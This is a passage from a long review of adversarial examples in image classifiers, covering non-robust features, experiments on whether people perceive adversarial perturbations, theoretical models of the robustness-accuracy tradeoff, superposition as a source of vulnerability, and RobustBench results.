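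Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of pictures from the same ten classes that differs somewhat from the original. The fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target network 55%. If the fragile patterns were oddities of the original files, these scores should have been much lower. But the two collections can share a lot, including the habits of photographers and the effects of cameras and image compression. A pattern that comes from any of these would predict labels in both collections even if it had nothing to do with the cats or deer in the pictures.

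The labels also make it hard to draw conclusions about science. In both collections, the correct label is the one people give when they look at the picture, so even a perfect classifier would only reproduce judgements people can already make, though it would use patterns they can't see. To test whether a network has found something new, scientists need labels that nobody could have supplied by looking, such as biopsy results or measurements taken years later.

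## Experiments on whether people can perceive adversarial changes

Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features incomprehensible to humans but did not test this on people. Other researchers have, mostly with forced-choice tests, in which a person has to pick one of a few answers even if none seems right. If an adversarial change means nothing to people, their answers should match the attacker's target no more often than chance.

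### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each. A burst of random patterns followed each photograph to limit how long the brain could process it, and the person then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The adversarial changes altered pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough for people to notice. The researchers computed the changes against ten networks at once and added a layer that blurred the input roughly as the eye does, because they expected changes made this way to carry over better to people.

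Any speckle makes a picture harder to recognize, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. People made more mistakes with the upright pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose first experiment appears to use the same data, reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points.

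In another condition, neither of the labels offered was correct. A person might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target label ("dog" in this example) significantly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Damaging the picture wouldn't by itself favour the target, so the alteration must have carried some information about it.

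The bias was significant among people's faster answers but not among their slowest, and typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people who had unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog pictures, people still made more errors with the adversarial pattern (13.5%) than with the control (8.9%). They acknowledge that the pattern may simply have covered up details that distinguish cats from dogs.

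### Small changes and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of only 2 to 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. The obvious content was the same in both versions, so people couldn't use it to choose. Someone guessing would pick each version 50% of the time.

| The two versions | People | Choices matching the network's (95% interval) | Other possible explanation |
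|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% | One version may just be sharper |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same pattern mirrored | 396 | 55–57% | People may pick the more distorted version |
| One object altered towards "cat", and towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% | The question is odd, so people may read it differently |

The last design is the most convincing because people saw the same pair under both questions, and their choice depended on whether the researchers asked for the more cat-like or the more truck-like version. A general preference for sharp or distorted pictures can't produce that difference. The researchers also tested separately whether distortion explained the choices for the mirrored patterns, and found that it did not.

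The effect is reliable but small. In the last design, with changes of 2 levels, people made the choice the attack intended 52% of the time. A neural network not used to compute the changes did so 85.3% of the time. People would score 52% if they detected the signal on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, while the network would need to detect it on about 71% of trials to reach its score. When people classified a single altered picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

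It is also unclear how far the result extends to the patterns that a single network uses. Veerabadran and colleagues again computed most of their changes against several networks together, which favours features that many networks share. People may also have been responding partly to ordinary features such as edges. In a further experiment, 396 people compared changes from two kinds of network and preferred those from the kind whose changes fell more along the edges of objects. Their preference for one picture over another correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength (rank correlation 0.16). This fits Springer and colleagues' proposal that many fragile features are small parts of visible ones.

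### Guessing what the machine answered

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures and asked them to guess the labels. They ran eight experiments with a total of 1,800 people. Five used "fooling images", which are abstract shapes or coloured static that a network labels as an object with high confidence. These are not adversarial examples in the sense of slightly altered pictures, because they have no original object for people to keep recognizing. In the first experiment, 200 people picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

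Zhou and Firestone explain this by distinguishing between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud may look like a dog, though nobody thinks it is one. A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels can't make this distinction in its output, so it labels a round golden blob a "bagel". A person who has to choose from the same list may well give the same answer without taking the blob for a bagel. On this view, some of the networks' strange answers arise because researchers make them choose from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone also asked 200 people to label the fooling images instead of guessing the machine's answer, and their agreement with the machine was about the same.

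In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to how Zhou and Firestone measured agreement between people and the machine. In most of their experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than expected from guessing. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough to count, and Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test, so they worked out the average agreement in each experiment.

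| Pictures and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same, but "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, pick one of 8 pictures for a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
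| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance in every experiment, so Zhou and Firestone did find an effect. But none of the 335 people who had 48 labels to choose from agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. The high agreement on photographs with a patch is little evidence that people can perceive hidden patterns, because the patch was visible and sometimes looked like a miniature of the target object.

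Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depends heavily on the answer options. They took ten of the fooling images and gave people four labels for each, so guessing would give 25% agreement. One picture contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". When the three other labels were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time on average over the ten pictures. Another 100 people chose between labels that suited the picture about equally well, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, and their agreement was 28.5%. They could see the colour and the curve, but these were not enough to pick out "volcano", whereas the network was over 99% confident with 1,000 labels available. The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to be difficult, so 28.5% is close to a worst case. The result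 still shows that people in the original experiment could do well by ruling out bad answers.

They also made new pictures that looked like static and asked people which of three matched a label. People agreed with the networks about as often as they would have by guessing, and no single picture produced agreement above that level. A final experiment used 20 pictures that had fooled at least nine out of ten networks. When given competing labels, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than they would have by guessing. So people don't necessarily share a pattern that many networks share, at least for fooling images.

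### Changes designed with robust networks

Image changes affect people more when they are designed using robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed such changes using adversarially trained networks. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to people from a pool of 119, who chose among nine kinds of animal, so random guesses would be right about 11% of the time. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes were designed to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to how often people failed to name the original animal. Changes of the same size designed using an ordinary network barely affected people.

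A budget of 30 is well below the typical distance of 130 between two photographs in ImageNet. But if the attacker spreads it evenly, each color value in the picture changes by about 20 brightness levels, more than eight times as much as in the main CIFAR-10 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. People can see a change of that size. They often see a different animal, and then the picture is no longer an adversarial example, because people don't judge it as before. Gaziv and colleagues therefore show the surprising result that a moderate change in the right direction can alter what people see, but they don't show that people respond to invisible patterns.

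Their null result for the ordinary network is compatible with the bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found at 2 levels, because a shift of a few percentage points in a side-by-side comparison could easily disappear when people have to choose an animal from nine options.

Brain measurements give similar results. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people's early visual areas responded differently to adversarial patterns than to random noise. The brain has to register that difference for it to affect a choice, but it may register the difference without using it. According to Gaziv and colleagues, single recording sites in monkeys' visual cortex are about as sensitive to targeted changes as single units deep in robust networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which images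 designed with robust networks altered responses in monkey cortex, and a 2026 study in which robust networks gave stronger control over neural responses than ordinary networks did.

An experiment by Reznik and colleagues suggests that robust networks do not always go by the same features as people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust networks confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. A person's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85% to 87% of the time, but matched the four networks' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

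These last figures sound worse than they are, because the two networks disagree on every picture. Exactly one of them matches any given choice, so the average over the four has to be 50%. The experiment shows that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training restricts a network's answers only very close to natural pictures, so it can remove fragile features and still leave a network with features that people don't use.

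### Detecting, noticing and using a signal

People can detect a signal, in the sense that it biases their choices, without noticing anything. They can also notice that a picture looks speckled without noticing that the speckle suggests a cat. The side-by-side experiments measured only the bias in people's choices, not what they noticed.

A tendency this small has little practical use. If each person independently had a 52% chance of choosing correctly on a given picture, a majority vote would need about 1,700 people to be right 95% of the time. Explaining the signal is harder still, because a person would have to say what in the picture suggests "cat", and none of these experiments asked participants to do that.

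In the experiment with coloured static, Zhou and Firestone found that people did better on later trials, and they suggest that training could improve the skill. But all eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have improved by ruling out pictures they had already used.

Whether training could work depends on why people miss the signal. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) suggests that human eyesight is less sharp or that the mind can't grasp fine patterns spread over a whole picture. Zhou and Firestone favour eyesight for cases like the panda, where they doubt anyone could see a gibbon. If eyesight were the only obstacle, amplifying the pattern would be enough, but Elsayed and colleagues note that people find no meaningful structure in the panda pattern even when it is magnified. Dujmović and colleagues add that networks also fail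 when an attacker changes an object's colour or pose, which people see perfectly well. So eyesight explains some cases, but in others people see the change and can't infer anything about the label from it.

Adversarial changes therefore vary in how visible they are to people. Changes too small for a screen to show, like the panda's, are invisible. Changes of 2 levels are nearly so, shifting people's choices by about two percentage points. Many changes designed with robust networks are visible. So people are not completely insensitive to what fools the networks, but the results are fully consistent with networks being able to classify pictures by signals that people can hardly use.

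The small effect on people gives some support to the view that the features are real. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute it to subtle statistics of natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. People did not learn to see from the networks' training data, so a pattern that influences them is less likely to be a quirk of that data. The support is modest because faint edges may account for part of the effect.

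None of these experiments trained people on the fixed-target pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used to train their networks. Researchers could show people these pictures, tell them the assigned label after each guess, and then test them with pairs of altered pictures like those of Veerabadran and colleagues. If people's choices rose well above 52%, the features would be merely unfamiliar to them.

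## Mathematical and toy models of what robustness costs

In a mathematical model, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can calculate how well any classifier could do with and without an attacker. Experiments on photographs can show that a network uses fragile features, but not whether a better training method would avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with robust training, because nobody knows everything a photograph contains.

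### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong measurement equals y with probability p, and d weak measurements follow a normal distribution whose mean, ηy, leans slightly towards the label:

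$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

When p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak measurement has the correct sign 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean, 0.1y, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or about 0.033, instead of 1. That mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

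An attacker can now shift every measurement by up to 0.2, a fifth of a weak measurement's standard deviation. Pushing all the weak measurements away from the label moves their average from 0.1y to −0.1y, which is on the wrong side of zero by three standard deviations of that average. The strong measurement is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign.

| Classifier goes by | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
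|---|---|---|
| One weak measurement | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Average of 900 weak measurements | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong measurement | 95% | 95% |

One might hope that a cleverer combination would get the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none does. If the budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard error of at most δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

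To prove the bound, let u be the classifier's error rate on natural inputs whose strong measurement is right, and v its error rate on those whose strong measurement is wrong. Its standard error is pu + (1 − p)v. When an input's strong measurement is right, the attack leaves that measurement pointing to y but makes the weak ones look as they would for −y. The attacked input then looks the same as natural inputs with label −y and a wrong strong measurement. A classifier that gets those natural inputs right must get the attacked one wrong, so it is correct on the attacked input with probability v. By the same reasoning, it is correct with probability u on attacked inputs whose strong measurement was wrong. Robust accuracy under this attack is therefore pv + (1 − p)u. For a standard error of δ, this is largest when u is 0 and v is δ/(1 − p), which gives the bound.

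With p = 0.95, the bound on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%, as Tsipras and colleagues report. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong measurement attains. A classifier that averages the weak measurements has an error rate of 0.135%, so its robust accuracy can be at most 2.6%, and it is actually 0.1%. To gain the last five points of standard accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak measurements when they contradict the strong one, and an attacker can imitate exactly those cases.

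Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a common linear method, finds the fragile solution when the weak measurements are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d, or 0.133 here). The trained classifier has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training on the same data gives every weak measurement a weight of zero. A weight w on a weak measurement adds ηw on average to the evidence for the correct label, but the attacker can take away εw. When ε = 2η, the attacker can remove twice what the measurement adds.

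They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels faintly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold, which depended on the size of the allowed perturbation. An ordinary classifier that used only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As the researchers added more weakly correlated pixels, it became more accurate and less robust. They also note that some faint correlations in a finite training set are due to chance, so part of what adversarial training discards may be worthless.

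### When the data and the attacker measure distance differently

In that model, adversarial training drops the weak measurements altogether. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a second model, in which robustness turns features down by degrees. Each class is a Gaussian cloud, with x drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, and the most accurate classifier is

$$\operatorname{sign}\!\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right).$$

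Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives a large weight to measurements that naturally vary little, because a small difference in them is informative. In effect, the classifier measures a change relative to the data's natural spread (the Mahalanobis distance), whereas the attacker's budget is a limit on plain L2 distance. In this model, a non-robust feature amounts to a direction in which the data hardly vary, so a change that is small in L2 distance is large in Mahalanobis distance.

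Ilyas and colleagues calculate how much an attack raises the classifier's loss. If s₁ to s_d are the variances of the data along their main directions, and C is the price the attacker pays for making a larger change, the increase is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C s_i}{C s_i-1}\right)^{2}-1\right].$$

The terms with the smallest variances dominate the sum. For a fixed total variance, the increase is lowest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the two ways of measuring distance agree.

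They also prove that robust training, for small budgets, still learns the correct mean but replaces Σ with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix I, which stands for the attacker's norm. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives a simpler formula for the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy on such data. Its weights are

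$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where }\tau\text{ solves}\quad \tau\,\lVert(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\rVert_2=\varepsilon,$$

and ε is the total L2 budget.

Suppose there are two independent measurements. The broad one has mean y and standard deviation 1, the sharp one has mean 0.2y and standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.3. The equation then gives τ ≈ 0.30.

| Classifier | Weight on the sharp measurement, relative to the broad one | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
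|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 20 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| Most robust | 0.84 | 87.8% | 78.0% |

Adding τ to each variance changes the weights as if the measurements were noisier than they are. The robust classifier weights the sharp measurement as if its variance were 0.31 instead of 0.01, so it still uses the measurement but loses most of the measurement's precision.

This is why Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a prior, an assumption imposed on the model rather than learned from the data. The assumption is that a change of a given L2 size should matter about equally in every direction, which need not be true of the data.

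The same calculation helps explain why robust models seem easier to interpret. Researchers often look at a model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input affects its answer most. In the example, the gradient of the most accurate classifier is 76 degrees from the line joining the centres of the two classes, while that of the most robust classifier is 29 degrees from it. A picture of the robust classifier's gradient would therefore look more like the difference between typical members of the two classes.

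Kumano's formula gives the best robust accuracy any classifier can reach, however complex, provided the attacker's budget is smaller than the length of μ. A larger network or unlimited data would therefore not recover the eleven points of standard accuracy that the robust classifier loses in the example.

### Reasons to think the cost is avoidable

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that an accurate and robust classifier exists in principle for photographs, which are not Gaussian-distributed. It reports that pictures from different classes differ by more than the usual limits on how much an attacker can change a picture. Suppose every cat picture differs from every dog picture by more than 2ε. If an attacker changes a cat picture by up to ε, it is still closer to the original than to any dog picture, so a rule that uses the label of the nearest known picture classifies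 it correctly.

But the data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. The L-infinity distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one measurement, and with 900 noisy measurements, at least one difference is almost certain to be large. Among 50,000 such inputs, the closest pair from opposite classes would be about 3 apart, roughly fifteen times the budget. A nearest-neighbour rule would classify all 50,000 correctly, attacked or not, but the theorem would still apply to new inputs. Gaps between the pictures researchers have collected are therefore weak evidence about pictures in general.

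A better reason for optimism about photographs is that people supplied the labels, and changes within the usual perturbation budgets rarely alter people's answers. Where labellers agree, human judgement is an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people don't respond to. But a model can beat people this way only if the labels contain information that a person looking at the test picture would miss, for instance because the labellers saw a sharper version. That may be true of some pictures, but probably not most. This reason for optimism doesn't apply when labels come from biopsies or later measurements, and in those cases there may be no robust classifier as accurate as the fragile one.

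Even if a good robust classifier exists, it can be hard to find through training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) attributes part of this difficulty to small training sets. It compares networks trained on different-sized samples of the same data, using the best result across several model sizes and training budgets for each sample size. The networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images.

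Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full training sets. If a shortage of data also explained the loss of standard accuracy, the loss should instead shrink as the training set grows. The paper's model suggests that a classifier loses little by ignoring hundreds of weakly predictive measurements when the sample is too small to reveal which class they indicate, but loses more when the sample is larger. The trend might reverse with much larger training sets, but these experiments give no sign that it does.

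Nakkiran argues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) that the model may simply be too simple. For one particular classification problem, every linear classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{standard error})^{\gamma}\;\ge\;1\qquad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach 100%. A more complex classifier might escape this limit.

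Suppose each of the 900 weak measurements in the earlier example is instead exactly 1 or −1, and equals y 55% of the time, so its mean is still 0.1y. Adding them up still gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, but this falls to 0.1% if an attacker shifts each measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong answer. A classifier that first rounds each measurement to 1 or −1 undoes the attack completely and stays 99.9% accurate, but no linear classifier can round. Rounding would not help in the original Gaussian version, where a shifted measurement looks like an ordinary one.

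### What happens as the budget shrinks

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, removed every restriction on the classifier. It can be any division of the space of inputs into two regions. They compared the region that the best robust classifier assigns to a class with the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to it. The Bayes classifier is the one with the lowest possible standard error. Within any bounded part of the space, no point of either region is further from the other region than

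- a constant times √ε, if the Bayes classifier's boundary may have corners
- a constant times ε, if the boundary is smooth.

The results assume that the Bayes classifier is unique and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as distance from the boundary increases.

In a one-dimensional example, making a classifier robust barely lowers its accuracy. Suppose measurements are normally distributed around 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, both with standard deviation 1, and 80% of the animals are dogs. The best boundary is at 0.693. An attacker who can shift each measurement by up to 0.1 effectively moves each class 0.1 closer to the other, so the best robust boundary is 0.693/0.9, or 0.770. Using that boundary raises the error rate without an attack from 11.21% to only 11.25%. The increase is small because cats and dogs are about equally common near the best boundary, so changing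 the classification there adds few errors.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers classifiers of every kind, because its proof uses only the probabilities with which a classifier gives each answer. Morris and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as a theorem about linear classifiers, when they contrast their own result with earlier ones about simple classifiers.

The two results are nevertheless compatible. Morris and colleagues show that the boundary returns to its best position as the budget goes to zero. Tsipras and colleagues fix a budget that is small next to the noise in each measurement but twice the size of η, the small offset in each measurement's average that carries the information. The bound from Morris and colleagues has an unspecified constant, so it doesn't rule out a large shift in the boundary at that budget. For smooth boundaries, the constant also grows in proportion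 to the number of dimensions if the other properties of the data stay the same, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

Morris and colleagues' guarantee is less practical with finite data, because it requires at least about (1/ε)^{Cd} samples, where d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 and a budget of ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^{6,900} images. Real images may have a much simpler structure than the theorem takes into account, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about networks trained on them.

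Whether a classifier must trade accuracy for robustness depends mostly on whether an allowed change can turn a typical input of one class into something that the other class also produces. In the Gaussian version of the 900 measurements, an allowed change can do this to every measurement except the strong one. Because the strong measurement is wrong 5% of the time, a classifier has to give up either accuracy or robustness. If it were always right (p = 1), a perfect robust classifier would exist, and any fragility would come from the training method. In the rounded version, the attacker produces values that never occur naturally, and a sufficiently flexible classifier can recognize and correct them. For real images, nobody can write down the distribution to check whether the tradeoff is avoidable.

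### Interference inside the network

So far, the fragility has come from the data. On the superposition account, it can come from the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer with fewer dimensions than features can't give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write out what follows. Let feature i have strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, so that the layer's activity h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

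$$v_j^{\top}h\;=\;a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It is usually small on natural inputs, because most features are absent and so most of the aᵢ are zero. A network can learn a threshold that filters out interference this small.

An attacker can make the interference terms add up. If 100 features share 20 dimensions, the overlap between two of them, vⱼᵀvᵢ, has to be about 0.2 on average (as a root mean square). Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of the other 99. A natural input that contains three of those 99 at strength 0.5 produces interference of at most 0.3. An attacker who changes all 99 by 0.05, each in the harmful direction, produces 0.99, about as much as if the feature were fully present. Changing the feature itself by 0.05 would add only 0.05. With a limit on the L2 norm of the change instead, the attacker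 gains less, about 2.2 times the effect of changing the feature directly.

If the feature stood for "gibbon", this perturbation would be a mixture of faint changes to 99 unrelated things, with no trace of a gibbon, and it might well look like noise.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using a simple model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs all 100. If the features are often present together, the network performs best when it stores only some of them. If they are rarely present, it can store more of them in superposition, because interference seldom does damage. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features were present across 30 networks and attacked each with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input size. Networks with more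 superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs.

They then trained the same kind of network adversarially, with half the inputs clean and half attacked. These networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared closely, the non-robust network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

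Nobody knows the full list of features in ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis tested the idea indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. This should work less well when more features share the layer. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately. In the last stage of the network, pictures altered by strong attacks activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean pictures, which fits the idea that an attack slightly changes many features at once.

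Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of any change except less superposition that would make the autoencoders more accurate. But if adversarial training removes features that are fragile in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues claim, the network would have fewer features to store. That could explain why superposition falls, and the fall would then be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause.

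### Do the dropped features come from the data?

Elimadi (2026) argues for that sequence in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* Elimadi used the same toy model but divided the 100 features beforehand into 30 "robust" ones, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 "non-robust" ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

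Given how Elimadi built the data, most of this outcome under adversarial training is unsurprising. The attack budget is 10% of the average size of an input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that size. The budget is therefore between about 0.9 and 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature several times over. Dropping a weak feature also adds little to the network's error, because the error is a squared difference and a weak feature contributes only 1/900 as much to it as a strong one. Without an attack, though, the small scale of the weak features doesn't force a network to drop them, as the ordinary networks show.

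The task also has no labels, since the network only has to reconstruct its input. Elimadi's weak features are therefore faint but not useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires a feature to correlate with the label. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak measurements together predict the label better than anything else does, so losing them reduces accuracy.

An earlier experiment in the same paper fits Elimadi's explanation less well. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was more fragile than another in the data, yet the adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones. This is not a general rule, because Elimadi chose the range of sparsity in which it happens consistently. Where it happens, the networks drop features because they lack the room to store them safely, which supports the idea that robustness uses up capacity.

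Stevinson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability. Their toy network receives separate pieces of evidence for each of several classes, passes them through a narrow layer and is trained to output the class with the most evidence. Because they know the correct answer for every possible input, they can tell whether an attack has caused an error or changed the correct class. They calculated the most effective attack from the directions of the classes, and a standard search found very similar attacks (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size they tried.

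This helps address an earlier doubt about the work of Elhage and colleagues. The doubt was that networks that pack in more features might be more vulnerable only because an attacker has more features to work with, whether or not those features interfere. In Stevinson and colleagues' network, the attacks stop when the layer is wide enough, even though the classes remain. Critics also cited a 2022 finding by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, although narrow layers should have to pack features more tightly. The finding is hard to interpret because a deep network can spread its features over more layers.

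The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the final step of vision transformers, a common type of image network. They tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack affected classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but standard accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional network, so overlap between classes in the final layer can't be the main reason they work. Interference in earlier layers could be, but the experiment didn't measure it. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

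### What robustness gives up on each account

If the fragility comes from the data, even a larger network has to stop using some predictive patterns to become robust. If it comes from superposition, the patterns themselves may be robust, but the way the network stores them makes them interfere with one another. Stevinson and colleagues say that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction lies relative to the directions that determine the output. Under superposition, a network of fixed size has to store fewer features to become robust, which may also lower its accuracy, but a large enough network could in principle keep them all.

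The accounts also differ on what a scientist could learn from a perturbation. If it alters a predictive pattern in the data, isolating that pattern might reveal something about the objects. If it works by interference, it may show only which features happen to overlap in the network's representation.

The pure interference view does not easily explain how networks trained on seemingly mislabelled pictures learned something true about ordinary photographs from the perturbations. Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. A second network could learn from these combinations only if it packed its features in a similar way.

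There is some evidence that separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated, but 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data pushed all the networks towards the same arrangement. Their image networks also developed similar overlaps between classes from different random starts. But in both cases the networks had the same design, whereas learning from mislabelled pictures also worked across designs.

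A direct test would be to give a real image network more room for the same features, without changing its training data, and measure whether it becomes robust without losing accuracy. Extra room could never achieve this on the data of Tsipras and colleagues. Stevinson and colleagues widened only the last layer, which is not enough for such a test because it leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

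## Measured gains and losses from making models robust or human-like

Without such a test, the best guide to what is lost by making networks robust is the networks researchers have built so far. Many of these appear in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack and corrects a score downwards when someone finds a stronger attack.

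### What robust networks lose today

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels allowed, the leading network on RobustBench has 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 94.8% and 0% for the ordinarily trained network on the same list. The gap of about one point in standard accuracy understates the loss from robust training, because the robust network is much larger and learned from 300 million extra computer-generated pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 99.5% accuracy for the best ordinary classifiers, so the robust network makes about twelve times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as they do.

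Bunzel also compared 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. These are the results for those with an exact match:

| Benchmark and budget | Robust networks | Average loss of standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity budget 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

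The averages include networks from as early as 2018, so they overstate what the best current methods lose. The figures for ordinary networks also come from other people's training runs, which used different recipes and sometimes different data. These differences could make the estimates too high or too low.

The loss stands out on CIFAR-100, where the top RobustBench entry has 75.2% standard and 42.7% robust accuracy. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten, and only 500 training images for each. Finer distinctions between classes may depend more on fragile features, or the networks may have too few examples to learn robust ones. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

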